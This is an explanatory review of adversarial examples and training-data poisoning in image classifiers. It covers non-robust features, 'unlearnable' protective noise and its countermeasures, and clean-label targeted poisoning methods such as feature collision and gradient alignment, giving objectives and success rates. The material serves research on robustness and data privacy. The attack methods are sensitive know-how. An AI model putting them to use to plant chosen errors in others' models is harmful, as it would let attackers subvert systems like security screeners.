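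Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data have no fragile patterns. He generated pictures that were all black or all white, added a little noise to the pixels, and gave 10% of the pictures the wrong label. A simple rule separates the two classes almost perfectly, even under very large perturbations. But once a deep network had trained long enough to memorise the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its classification of almost every test picture. The same network had been robust after a single pass through the training data.

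Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial examples, and they saw Nakkiran's result as support for part of their theory. They had trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures, and the designs that learned most from those pictures were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made on the original network. Nakkiran's perturbations fit this trend, since they hardly transfer to other networks and networks learn little from them. This suggests that someone tampering with training data is unlikely to teach another network much with a perturbation that fools only the surrogate model.

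Nakkiran's criticism of the definition is harder to answer. Any robust feature can be added to a quantity that is zero on every natural picture but that a small perturbation can make very large. The sum matches the robust feature on all natural data, so it is useful, but an attacker can reverse it. Every dataset therefore has "non-robust features" in the formal sense, whether or not any network uses them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition admits such constructions, but argue that the experiments establish something stronger, since a network could not have learned to classify normal pictures from them. This seems right, so the case for non-robust features rests more on the relabelling experiment than on the formal definition.

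### Where the dispute stands

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) made the most recent attempt to settle this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They accept that both kinds of adversarial example exist and count them. They first repeated the earlier experiments on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on relabelled pictures reached 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. With perturbations of Nakkiran's kind, they reached 11.3% and 7.8%, close to or below chance.

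To sort individual adversarial examples, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random weights. They measured how much the copies' average output changed when they perturbed the picture, then divided that change by the typical difference between clean pictures of the two classes involved. A score near 0 means the average output barely changes, and Crawford and colleagues call such an example an "adversarial bug". A score of 1 means it changes as much as if the picture had really changed class.

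The balance shifts quickly with the budget. Among successful attacks on a standard network, the share scoring below 0.1 was:

| Budget | Share scoring below 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

At the smallest perturbation budgets, most attacks exploit a quirk of one network, but at 8/255, the budget most common in research on tampered training data, nearly all exploit features that separately trained networks share. Adversarial training raised the average perturbation needed to manipulate shared features from about 3 levels to about 13.

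Bugs are also fragile. When Crawford and colleagues applied the random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes that they had used in training, 95.1% of standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label. Of the non-transferring ones, only 3.9% kept it and 85.7% went back to the correct label. Developers often apply such changes to every training picture, so a perturbation this fragile would probably be disrupted before a network could learn from it.

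The four copies have the same design and training procedure as the attacked network, so the score cannot separate a pattern in the data from a quirk that this design always produces. Crawford and colleagues note that the method depends on networks from different random starts reaching similar solutions, which may not happen for every design and dataset.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised a broader doubt in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* by changing the type of training. All the results so far come from supervised learning, in which every picture has a label. In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled pictures, for example by filling in missing patches or removing added noise. Researchers usually measure how much such a network has learned by training a simple linear classifier on its internal representations.

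Li and colleagues used a standard supervised network to build a training set of mainly non-robust features, and an adversarially trained network to build one of robust features. They trained networks on each set using one supervised and three self-supervised methods, then divided each result by what the same method achieved on normal pictures. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the networks had the same design. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts tied to one training method than real properties of the pictures.

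A shortcut is usually an easily learned pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in later use. Non-robust features do not quite fit that description, because they also help a supervised network on new, normal pictures. The work of Li and colleagues limits how far the relabelling result extends, because one kind of network may learn very little from a pattern that another kind learns from. It doesn't undermine the finding that such patterns can steer supervised training, whether or not the features are "real".

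Such patterns have also been hard to remove from a dataset. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt CIFAR-10 so that each picture matched the original only in the features used by an adversarially trained network. A network trained normally on the rebuilt pictures kept 48.2% accuracy under an attack of length 0.25, while one trained on the original pictures kept about 4.5%. Crawford and colleagues repeated this and tested it at 8/255, where accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that most of the attacks again exploited non-robust features, which the network had apparently learned from pictures made to contain only robust ones.

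### From learning to poisoning

Nakkiran noticed that the relabelling experiment is nearly an attack on training data. If someone perturbs every cat picture towards "deer" but keeps the label "cat", a network that learns to associate the faint deer pattern with "cat" will later call normal deer cats. By the symmetry of the labels, the 43.7% result implies that a network trained on correctly labelled, barely altered pictures would mislabel about 43.7% of normal test pictures in this way. Nakkiran derived this figure without running the experiment, but a similar effect occurred in the network described earlier, whose accuracy fell to 6.25% when it was trained on adversarial examples that kept their original labels.

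Deliberate shortcuts, such as the synthetic patterns that Yu and colleagues added, do not depend on any natural feature. Shortcuts can also arise by accident, when a pattern unrelated to a picture's subject happens to match the labels in a dataset.

### Traces nobody planted

Image borders are a simple case. *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, reports that researchers led by Brandon Carter looked for the smallest part of a picture that a trained network needs. They covered more and more of the picture for as long as the network remained confident. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 still made confident predictions with 95% of the picture missing. Some classifiers identified a picture with over 90% confidence mainly from its borders, and a network could recognise traffic lights and street signs from particular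 backgrounds or patterns of sky.

People can see the pixels that remain in these pictures, but find them meaningless. They miss the connection between the pixels and the label, whereas with a change of two brightness levels they miss the change itself. The experiment tested networks on cut-down pictures after training, so it shows what they had come to rely on but doesn't isolate how that pattern affected training. Ordinary test scores don't reveal this reliance, because the same borders and backgrounds also predict the label in the test pictures.

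Equipment can leave traces that are harder to see. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) followed one such trace from the machine to the diagnosis. They examined four medical scanners that fire laser pulses into tissue and form an image from the resulting ultrasound. The scanners were all the same model but differed in sensor noise, laser energy and faulty sensors. Some of the differences were easy to see in images of patients, where one scanner produced rings and streaks and another produced different streaks.

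Bender and colleagues corrected the images to reduce these artefacts. The statistical dependence between the images and the scanner fell from 0.440 to 0.189, but was still much stronger than that between the images and the patients' health, which was 0.043. They then trained networks to tell which of two scanners had produced a corrected image. The networks ranked the images perfectly, scoring 1.0, where guessing gives 0.5.

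Visible leftovers cannot easily explain all of this. The networks still scored 0.98 when given only a patch of tissue 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the image, recorded at several wavelengths of light. The score fell to 0.74 with a single wavelength. Bender and colleagues did not ask radiologists to identify the scanner from the same patches, so the evidence that people would miss the cue is indirect.

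They also tested whether the fingerprint affects what a network learns about disease, using the task of detecting peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. The researchers varied how strongly illness was correlated with scanner in the training data, measured by a coefficient from −1 to 1, where 0 means no correlation. At −0.5, with groups of equal size, about three quarters of the patients from one scanner would be ill and about a quarter of those from the other.

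A network trained at −0.5 did well when the test group had the same or a stronger imbalance, and worse as the imbalance weakened or reversed. It tended to diagnose disease in images from one scanner and health in images from the other. When illness and scanner matched completely in training, the network's answers depended on the scanner alone. Maps showed that the image areas influencing its decisions shifted from the tissue to regions above the skin and near the edges, where scanner noise is strongest.

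The experimenters changed only which patients went into the training set, not the images themselves, and the network learned a different rule. When they chose patients so that illness and scanner were unrelated, the network's accuracy was stable across all test sets and similar for both scanners.

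## Perturbations that stop a network learning from data

The scanner fingerprints misled a network by accident, but researchers also add faint patterns to pictures on purpose, so that anyone who trains on the pictures gets a poor network. The usual aim is to let people protect their photographs before posting them, so that a company that collects them without permission cannot learn from them. *Learning to Confuse* (2019), an early attempt, describes its method as a "training time analogy of adversarial examples". Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one behind *MetaPoison*, introduced the best-known version in *Unlearnable Examples*.

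### Error-minimising noise

An attacker making an adversarial example looks for a perturbation that raises the loss. Huang and colleagues looked for one that lowers it:

minimise averageᵢ [min over δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)] over θ, subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

The weights and the noise both change to reduce the same loss, which makes this a min-min problem, whereas adversarial training is a min-max problem.

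The person protecting the pictures solves the problem on a surrogate model. For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the procedure is:

1. Train the surrogate for ten steps on pictures that carry the current noise.
2. Hold the weights fixed and adjust each picture's noise in 20 small steps that lower the loss, clipping it to the budget.
3. Repeat until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed pictures.

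The noise can differ for every picture or be the same for all pictures in a class. Per-class noise takes less work to make, since Huang and colleagues could design it using a fifth of the training pictures. But it is easier to detect, because averaging the pictures in a class can reveal the shared pattern.

A network learns little from an example it already classifies correctly with high confidence. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct label, and its gradient with respect to that label's score is p − 1. The gradient's size is 0.9 when p = 0.1, but only 0.001 when p = 0.999. The gradient for every weight depends on the gradients with respect to the scores, so a picture with very low loss hardly changes the weights, whatever it shows.

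This account leaves out that a new network starts from random weights, so the noise cannot lower its loss until training has linked the noise to the labels. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023) followed that process on CIFAR-10 in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*. For the first three passes through the data, accuracy rose on both the perturbed training pictures and clean test pictures. Then training accuracy jumped and test accuracy fell sharply. So the network stopped learning about the pictures' content and lost some of what it had already learned.

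In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a standard network trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures labelled about 95% of clean test pictures correctly. Per-image noise reduced this to 19.93% and per-class noise to 16.42%. The noise also reduced the accuracy of three network designs other than the surrogate's, to between 18.89% and 29.00% for per-image noise and between 13.45% and 16.93% for per-class noise.

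They then tried a more realistic case with a collection of face photographs of 10,575 people. They perturbed the training photographs of 50 of these people, using noise designed on photographs of 100 people from another collection. The trained network identified the 50 people in only 16% of their unaltered test photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else.

### Error-maximising noise

Ordinary adversarial examples can also ruin training, even though they raise the loss. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a new network on adversarial examples that kept their correct labels, which reduced its accuracy to 6.25%. The network reached 99.99% accuracy on the perturbed pictures it was trained on, but only 6.16% on the clean originals of those pictures.

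The new network confused the same classes that the attack had paired. When Fowl and colleagues perturbed pictures of dogs towards "cat" but kept the label "dog", the network trained on them later classified clean pictures of cats as dogs. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when they replaced the correct labels with the ones the attacked network gave the perturbed pictures. This is direct evidence for the effect that Nakkiran had predicted from the relabelling experiment.

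On the full ImageNet collection, which has 1,000 labels, the attack's effect depended on how the wrong classes were chosen. With perturbations limited to 8/255, an attack that only raised the loss reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while one that pushed each class towards its own fixed wrong class reduced it to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the simpler attack pushes many pictures towards the same few classes, so its patterns carry little information about the label.

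Huang and colleagues reported that per-image error-maximising noise does not stop a network learning, but Fowl and colleagues found that it can. The disagreement may arise because Fowl and colleagues used 250 optimisation steps instead of 20 and designed the noise to withstand random changes to the pictures, though they also found that many other settings worked. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) reported that this noise does less damage when the developer trains for fewer passes over the data.

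Error-minimising and error-maximising noise have opposite objectives but can have the same result, because both add a pattern that matches the label in training and is easier to learn than the picture's content. Clean pictures don't contain the error-minimising pattern, so the network performs at about chance on them. Error-maximising noise contains features that occur naturally in another class, so the network gives clean pictures of that class the wrong label and can do worse than chance. The two kinds of training perturbation in the linear example differed in the same way.

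Liu and colleagues, who made such noise with only a linear surrogate, also measured how similar the gradients from clean pictures were to those from perturbed versions, for several kinds of noise. Within ten passes through the data, the two were nearly at right angles, so a training step on the perturbed pictures barely moved the weights in the direction that clean pictures would have moved them.

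### How far the shortcut explanation goes

The common explanation is that the noise acts as a shortcut. Yu and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear classifier to the perturbations alone, each labelled with its picture's class. The classifier fitted 100% of the error-minimising perturbations and between 91.5% and 100% of the error-maximising ones, but only 49.9% of clean pictures. Classes that a linear classifier can tell apart are called linearly separable. Yu and colleagues' synthetic patterns, described earlier, show that linear separability can be enough to cause the damage. Generating these patterns for CIFAR-10 took under three seconds, compared with about an hour for error-minimising noise.

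Adding the pictures back does not necessarily hide the pattern. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, gave each CIFAR-10 class its own random pattern at 8/255, and a linear classifier built from those patterns sorted 49,963 of the 50,000 perturbed pictures correctly. They also proved that such data are linearly separable with a probability of at least

1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32))

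where N is the number of pictures, C the number of classes and d the count of numbers in each picture. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 this expression is far below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing there. The experiment is much better evidence than the proof at this scale.

In a stricter test, Huang and colleagues added the per-class noise of one class to clean test pictures of another. Networks predicted the noise's class more than 75% of the time when only 20% of their training pictures had carried error-maximising noise. Error-minimising noise produced a similar rate only when at least 80% of the training pictures carried it. Below that share, the visible content still had considerable influence on the predictions.

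Zhu and colleagues instead shifted every pixel value by half the brightness range, which damaged the content but left the noise in place. This shift greatly reduces the accuracy of a network trained on clean pictures. A network trained on pictures with per-image error-minimising noise still classified perturbed pictures with 100% accuracy after an upward shift and 97.85% after a downward one, while its accuracy on clean pictures was about 10%.

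Perturbations do not have to be linearly separable to stop a network learning, however. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) showed this in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* with autoregressive noise, in which a fixed formula for each class generates pixel values from their neighbours. A linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of these perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean pictures. Yet a deep network trained on the perturbed pictures reached just 13.77% accuracy on clean ones. A small two-layer convolutional network, which looks for local patterns, can separate the perturbations, so "easy for the network to learn" is a better description of the noise than "linearly separable", though less precise.

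### What the network still learns

A network with low test accuracy may still have learned something useful. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the poisoned networks, using 5,000 clean images. If the earlier layers had learned only noise, they should have been no more useful than layers with random weights, which gave 35.97% accuracy. The table shows the best result from any point in training.

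| Training data | Accuracy after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|
| No training (random weights) | 35.97% |
| Error-maximising noise | 69.99% |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% |
| Error-minimising noise, per image | 39.56% |
| Error-minimising noise, per class | 34.09% |

The high figure for error-maximising noise makes sense if the network learned real features but attached them to the wrong labels, because the new last layer can correct the labels. Error-minimising noise left very few useful features to recover. With autoregressive noise, useful features appeared in the first few passes through the data and later disappeared, much as Dang and colleagues observed.

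A developer can also use the shortcut to find and remove the noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the perturbed pictures, then subtracted from each picture x its component along the directions that the classifier used:

x′ = x − QQᵀx

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the classifier's weights. With per-class error-minimising noise, this method raised a deep network's accuracy from 14.49% to 89.98%. Accuracy reached 65.17% with per-image noise, but only 14.74% with error-maximising noise. Per-class noise does the most damage when a developer doesn't suspect it, but it is also the easiest to remove.

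### Clean pictures in the training set

Most of these results depend on perturbing every training image. When Huang and colleagues added per-image noise to all the CIFAR-10 training images, accuracy was 19.93%. It was 86.85% with noise on 80% of the images and 93.10% with noise on 40%.

Whether this counts as failure depends on the aim. Training on the clean 20% alone gave 84.30% accuracy, so the 40,000 perturbed pictures added only about 2.5 percentage points. Fowl and colleagues found that adding a perturbed half to a clean half reduced accuracy from 92.48% to 92.20%. In both cases, the perturbations largely succeeded in making the pictures useless to a developer, but not in damaging the developer's network.

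*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports 92.51% accuracy when a training set contains equal numbers of perturbed and clean CIFAR-10 pictures. Fowl and colleagues obtained almost exactly the same accuracy from the clean half alone, which suggests that the network gained little from the perturbed pictures. The 2025 paper nevertheless treats such results as a failure of existing methods.

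The noise has a stronger effect when it is added to every training image in a class. Yu and colleagues put error-minimising noise on a single CIFAR-10 class, and accuracy on that class fell to 2.4% while accuracy on the others stayed at 94.6%. The face experiment worked for the same reason, because the developer in it had no clean photographs of the 50 people. In practice, a developer would probably have clean photographs of anyone with years of pictures already online.

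Developers may also be able to find the perturbed pictures in a mixed collection. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, used a method that relies on networks learning perturbed pictures faster than clean ones. With 40% of the pictures perturbed, the average of the method's two error rates (missed perturbed pictures and false alarms) was 7.9% for error-minimising noise. For autoregressive noise it was 41.5%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. If a developer discards the perturbed pictures, they stay out of training, as the people who perturbed them wanted, so detection harms those people only if the developer cleans the pictures instead.

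### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the most reliable remedy, because it makes a network rely less on fragile patterns such as the noise. Fu, He and colleagues (2022) measured the effect in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, varying how far the developer perturbs pictures during training. The protective noise had a budget of 8/255 throughout. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test pictures was:

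| Developer's budget | Clean data | Error-minimising noise | Error-maximising noise | Robust error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66% | 13.20% | 22.51% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 92.16% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 90.53% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 89.55% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 88.02% | 48.16% |

Fowl and colleagues argue that adversarial training is a poor option for developers because it is slow and reduces accuracy, citing a fall from 76.13% to 47.91% for one network on ImageNet. The accuracy losses in the table look smaller. Adversarial training with a budget of 1/255 undid nearly all the damage from error-maximising noise and lowered accuracy on clean data by less than one percentage point. Against error-minimising noise, the developer needed a budget of about 3/255 and lost about four points.

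### Compression, purification and pretrained networks

Remedies that take less computation change the pictures before training, and their results vary with the noise. Huang and colleagues found that mixup, which blends random pairs of pictures and their labels, raised accuracy to 58.51% with per-image error-minimising noise, but only to 17.63% with per-class noise. Fowl and colleagues found that blurring did little against error-maximising noise, leaving accuracy at 11.94%.

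In 2023, Zhuoran Liu, Zhengyu Zhao and Martha Larson proposed a compression-based remedy called "image shortcut squeezing". Its three operations are JPEG compression, conversion to greyscale and a reduction in the number of brightness levels. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which contains much of the noise. *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders* (2024) repeated the tests with JPEG quality set to 10, a very strong compression, and with two bits per colour value, which leaves four brightness levels. Most results closely matched the originals, except that greyscale did much less than expected against some error-minimising noise.

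Purification uses a second network to rebuild each picture without the noise. The 2024 paper does this with a network that can pass on only a limited amount of information about each picture. Another method, AVATAR, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator that works by removing noise. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the diffusion model had been trained on the clean CIFAR-10 pictures. A developer who already had those would have little need for the protected versions, so such tests probably overstate how well the method would work in practice.

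The experiments described so far trained networks from random weights, but many developers start from a network already trained on other pictures. Dang and colleagues tested a similar case. They copied the first half of a network trained on clean CIFAR-10 into a new network, froze it and trained the rest on unlearnable pictures. This network did better on clean test pictures than one in which they had copied and frozen the last half. Good early layers therefore seem to offer some protection against the noise, although these layers had learned from clean versions of the same dataset rather than from other pictures. Dang and colleagues used this finding to design a training method that detects when the network is learning the noise and then gradually slows learning, starting with the early layers.

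### Noise designed to survive adversarial training

The last column of the table above shows a reply to adversarial training. Fu and colleagues designed noise to minimise the loss that remains after the developer has perturbed the picture:

minimise averageᵢ [min over δᵢ of max over αᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ + αᵢ, yᵢ)] over θ

Here δ is the protective noise and α is the developer's perturbation. If the developer's budget is at least as large as the protector's, the developer can choose α = −δ and cancel the noise. The worst-case loss then cannot fall below the loss on the clean picture. The protector therefore needs the larger budget, but increasing it makes the noise easier to see.

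Designing this protective noise for CIFAR-10 took 22.6 hours, compared with 0.4 hours for ordinary error-minimising noise. Much of the extra time went to averaging over random crops and flips. Without that step the noise gave no protection, and accuracy under adversarial training at 4/255 was 89.41%, within 0.1 points of the accuracy on clean data. *Stable Unlearnable Example* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) cut the time to about 6 hours by designing the noise against random perturbations instead of worst-case ones. This noise also reduced accuracy at 4/255 to 30.26%, compared with 46.72% for the earlier method.

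Robust noise has failed in other tests. Fu and colleagues designed their noise on one type of network, but a different type, DenseNet-121, reached 81.48% accuracy at 4/255, compared with 83.27% on clean data. They also tested a training set that was 80% protected. Adversarial training at 4/255 reached 88.09% on the whole set and 79.41% on the clean fifth alone, so including the protected images raised the developer's accuracy by almost nine points. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues raised the developer's budget to 8/255, equal to the protector's, accuracy on fully protected data reached 87.07%, compared with 87.16% for the same training on clean data.

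### Whether the noise protects personal data

The case for protection depends on people's perturbed pictures contributing little to an ordinary training run, and the evidence that they contribute little is fairly good. Fowl and colleagues suggest that social media companies could add the noise to all their users' pictures, which would solve the problem of coverage. Doing so would also serve the companies' commercial interest in keeping the data to themselves.

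A network can recognise people without having learned from their photographs. In their face experiment, Huang and colleagues had the network pick a name from a fixed list. They also tested verification, in which a network judges whether two photographs show the same person. When the noise protected only 50 people, the network still verified them well because it had learned to compare faces from the other 10,525. Verification failed only when the noise covered the entire training set, which lowered the score from 0.9975 to 0.5321 (guessing scores 0.5).

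Sandoval-Segura and colleagues add that nobody can update a photograph once others have copied it. The noise has to withstand every training method that developers use later, while a developer needs only one that works. Current countermeasures rarely restore the full accuracy of training on clean data, but they come within several percentage points of it. The noise is therefore a weak basis for promising privacy, although the same experiments show conclusively that faint noise can control what a network learns when it is trained without countermeasures.

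A mathematical guarantee would answer this objection, and researchers have recently looked for one. Zhu and colleagues proved that if the protector's perturbation budget is more than four times the developer's, there is noise that keeps the data linearly separable even after the developer's perturbations. If the protector's budget is 8/255, the guarantee covers adversarial training only when the developer's budget is below 2/255. The theorem is also about the training data, and does not itself limit the network's accuracy on clean pictures.

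*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* chooses noise within a budget to maximise an estimate of the Bayes error, which is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a given data distribution. The noise is meant to make the classes overlap, whereas a shortcut makes them easier to separate. The paper reports that its noise stays effective when the training set also contains clean pictures. However, a high Bayes error on the perturbed data doesn't guarantee low accuracy on clean test pictures, because they come from a different distribution.

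*SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, lists another method, Provably Unlearnable Examples, that aims to reduce the "certified learnability" of data. A certificate covers only the networks and training methods in its assumptions, and the owner of a photograph cannot control which ones a developer uses. Most of the other variants in *SoK* are designed to withstand a particular obstacle, such as adversarial training, damaged pixels or a change of dataset. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes further extensions, including noise for pictures paired with text.

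## Perturbations that plant a chosen error in a classifier

Noise that stops a network from learning is easy to notice, because accuracy collapses when the developer tests on clean pictures. Some attackers instead want a network that works normally but gives one picture, the target, a wrong label they chose in advance. They never alter the target. Geiping and colleagues give the example of a security system that classifies images of luggage correctly, except that it labels the attacker's own bag as safe.

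In clean-label poisoning, the attacker makes small changes to real training pictures of dogs so that a network trained on them labels the target bird as a dog. The labels on the dog pictures still look correct to a person checking them. Deep networks can memorise almost any example, so the attacker could also add a picture of the bird to the training set with the label "dog", but a person checking the labels would spot it.

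### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues start with a picture b from the class whose label they want the target to get. They then look for a picture x that resembles b in its pixels but resembles the target z in the network's internal representation:

minimise ‖h(x) − h(z)‖² + λ‖x − b‖² over x

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that the network's last layer receives for input x, and λ sets how closely x must resemble b. Retraining that layer to label x "dog" tends to make the network label the target "dog" too.

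Such a poison is also an adversarial example, since the original network would give it the label of the target's class. Training on the poison with its correct label is much like adversarial training, but has the side effect of making the network misclassify the target. Shafahi and colleagues note that it also makes the network more resistant to similar adversarial examples.

The attack works best in transfer learning, where a developer takes a network trained on other pictures and retrains only its last layer. In a test with dogs and fish, Shafahi and colleagues added one poisoned picture to 1,800 clean training pictures, and repeated this for 1,099 targets. The network mislabelled every target, with a median confidence of 99.6%, while overall accuracy fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. A version that changed each pixel value by at most two brightness levels worked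 equally well. The conditions favoured the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 pictures to fit, so it could fit the poisoned picture whatever its label. Shafahi and colleagues say that a perfect success rate is not generally possible in transfer learning.

Retraining every layer defeats a single poison, because the early layers adapt. Shafahi and colleagues countered this by using about 50 poisons and blending a faint copy of the target into each, like a watermark. The network then classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. But a watermark at 30% opacity can change a pixel value by up to 76 levels, far more than the usual limit of 8. They judged such watermarks often hard to recognise in small pictures, but did not test this with viewers. Their network also started from weights already trained on clean pictures. In *MetaPoison*, Huang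 and colleagues tested feature collision on networks trained from scratch, that is, from random weights, and it never succeeded.

### Looking ahead in training

Huang and colleagues' method, which looks two training steps ahead, was the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. They altered 500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 on top of a slight shift in colours. The trained network gave the target the chosen label in 40–90% of cases, depending on the classes and the network's design. Some attacks worked with only five altered pictures, and occasionally one was enough.

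The method also worked on a network already trained on clean data, where 25 poisons without any watermark had a 100% success rate. The poisons were not near the target in the network's internal representation, but retraining still moved the target across the boundary to the dog side. A defence that looks for training pictures represented near those of another class might therefore miss these poisons.

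Huang and colleagues also used this method to alter pictures of birds so that the network would no longer recognise a particular bird as a bird. Someone might similarly submit altered photographs of themselves to avoid being recognised later. The attack worked in all 20 networks they trained, but it required altering 10% of the training data, which in CIFAR-10 is every picture of a bird. They then uploaded poisoned data to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a network without revealing its design. With 0.5% of the pictures altered, the attack succeeded a little over 15% of the time.

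### Gradient alignment

Geiping and colleagues asked what the forbidden training example, the target z with the wrong label t, would have contributed to training. The answer is its gradient, ∇θ L(θ, z, t). The attacker cannot add that example, but can perturb a set of permitted pictures so that their combined gradient points the same way:

minimise 1 − cos(∇θ L(θ, z, t), Σᵢ ∇θ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)) over δ, subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε

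The cosine is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine ignores the gradients' lengths, which vary too much during training to match throughout.

To see why alignment steers learning, let A(θ) = L(θ, z, t) be the attacker's loss and g the gradient that the developer uses for a training step of size η. If the step is small, the attacker's loss changes by about

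A(θ − ηg) − A(θ) ≈ −η ‖∇θA‖ ‖g‖ cos φ

where φ is the angle between ∇θA and g. As long as the cosine is positive, each step the developer takes to lower the training loss also lowers the attacker's loss.

Faint perturbations can do this because small contributions add up, as in the linear classifier described earlier. Thirty-two pictures that each carry a copy of the target at 8/255 of its full strength together contain about one full copy, although none of them looks much like the target.

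Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the steps are small enough, the attacker's loss falls at every step and its gradient eventually shrinks to zero. The final loss may still be high, because the gradient can also vanish at a poor solution. The proof also assumes alignment throughout training, but the attacker designs the perturbations using a single set of weights. In measurements, however, the average cosine between the gradients stayed positive throughout training in a poisoned network, while in a clean one it turned negative after the early stages.

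The method needs only one trained surrogate model and the pictures to be altered. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet in under four hours on their hardware, and estimated that *MetaPoison* would have taken over 500 days. When the developer used random crops and flips, the success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 32.5%, but designing the perturbations to withstand these changes raised it to 91.25%. Researchers have since used gradient alignment against game-playing agents, and others have designed poisons for text-to-image models.

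### How much data the attacker needs

The main results come from quite different conditions:

| Attack | Developer's training | Data changed | Budget | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Last layer only, dogs and fish | 1 picture (0.06%) | 2/255 | 100% |
| Feature collision with watermark | All layers, starting from trained weights, CIFAR-10 | About 50 pictures (0.1%) | No fixed limit; 30% watermark | About 60% |
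| Looking ahead (*MetaPoison*) | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 8/255 plus colour shift | 40–90% |
| Gradient alignment | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 16/255 | 90% |
| Gradient alignment | From scratch, ImageNet | 0.05% | 8/255 | 80% |

The ImageNet figure of 0.05% makes the attack look easier than it is. Huang and colleagues point out that in a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, each class holds only 0.1% of the pictures. Geiping and colleagues took all their altered pictures from the class whose label they wanted the target to get, so 0.05% of the data is about half of that class. In CIFAR-10, 1% of the data is a tenth of one class.

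Someone posting pictures online would rarely control half of the examples in any class. Spreading the poisoned pictures across classes avoids this problem but is less efficient. When Huang and colleagues altered 10% of the pictures in each CIFAR-10 class, the classifier gave a target bird the chosen label 40–50% of the time.

### The common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues showed how much an attack's success depends on the training recipe, then built a benchmark that tests every attack under the same conditions. It limits perturbations to 8/255, picks targets and classes at random, and assumes the developer augments the training data with ordinary crops and flips. Each CIFAR-10 result is an average over 100 trials.

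In the transfer learning tests, the developer retrained the last layer on 2,500 pictures, 25 of them poisoned. In the tests of training from scratch, the attacker altered 500 of 50,000 pictures and knew one of the three network designs. Two of the attacks, convex polytope and bullseye polytope, are successors to feature collision that surround the target's internal representation with those of several poisoned pictures. Two others are backdoors, which also need a patch on the test picture.

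| Attack | Success in original conditions | Last layer, known network | Last layer, unknown network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye polytope | Not repeated | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Gradient alignment | Not repeated | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
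| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% |

Only gradient alignment had much effect on networks trained from scratch. Geiping and colleagues reported a slightly higher figure on the same benchmark, 29.67%, and reached 40.67% by designing the perturbations on six networks of three designs. That is less than half of the 90% they achieved at 16/255 on a design they knew. A success rate of 26% could still satisfy an attacker, because a failed attempt leaves the network's accuracy normal, so nobody has a reason to look for the attack.

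The ranking also depends on the data. On TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 pictures in 200 classes, bullseye polytope succeeded 44% of the time and gradient alignment 32% when networks were trained from scratch. Those figures come from only 25 trials. The attacker altered 250 pictures, again half of a class. When Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoned share at 1% and varied the size of the training set, they found no consistent trend, so results on small training sets are a poor basis for predicting results on much larger ones.

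These attacks also depend on the exact target image. Flipping it left to right reduced feature collision's success rate from 92% to 7%. An attacker who wants a camera to overlook a particular car cannot know in advance exactly how the car will appear in the image.

### Which pictures are easy to poison

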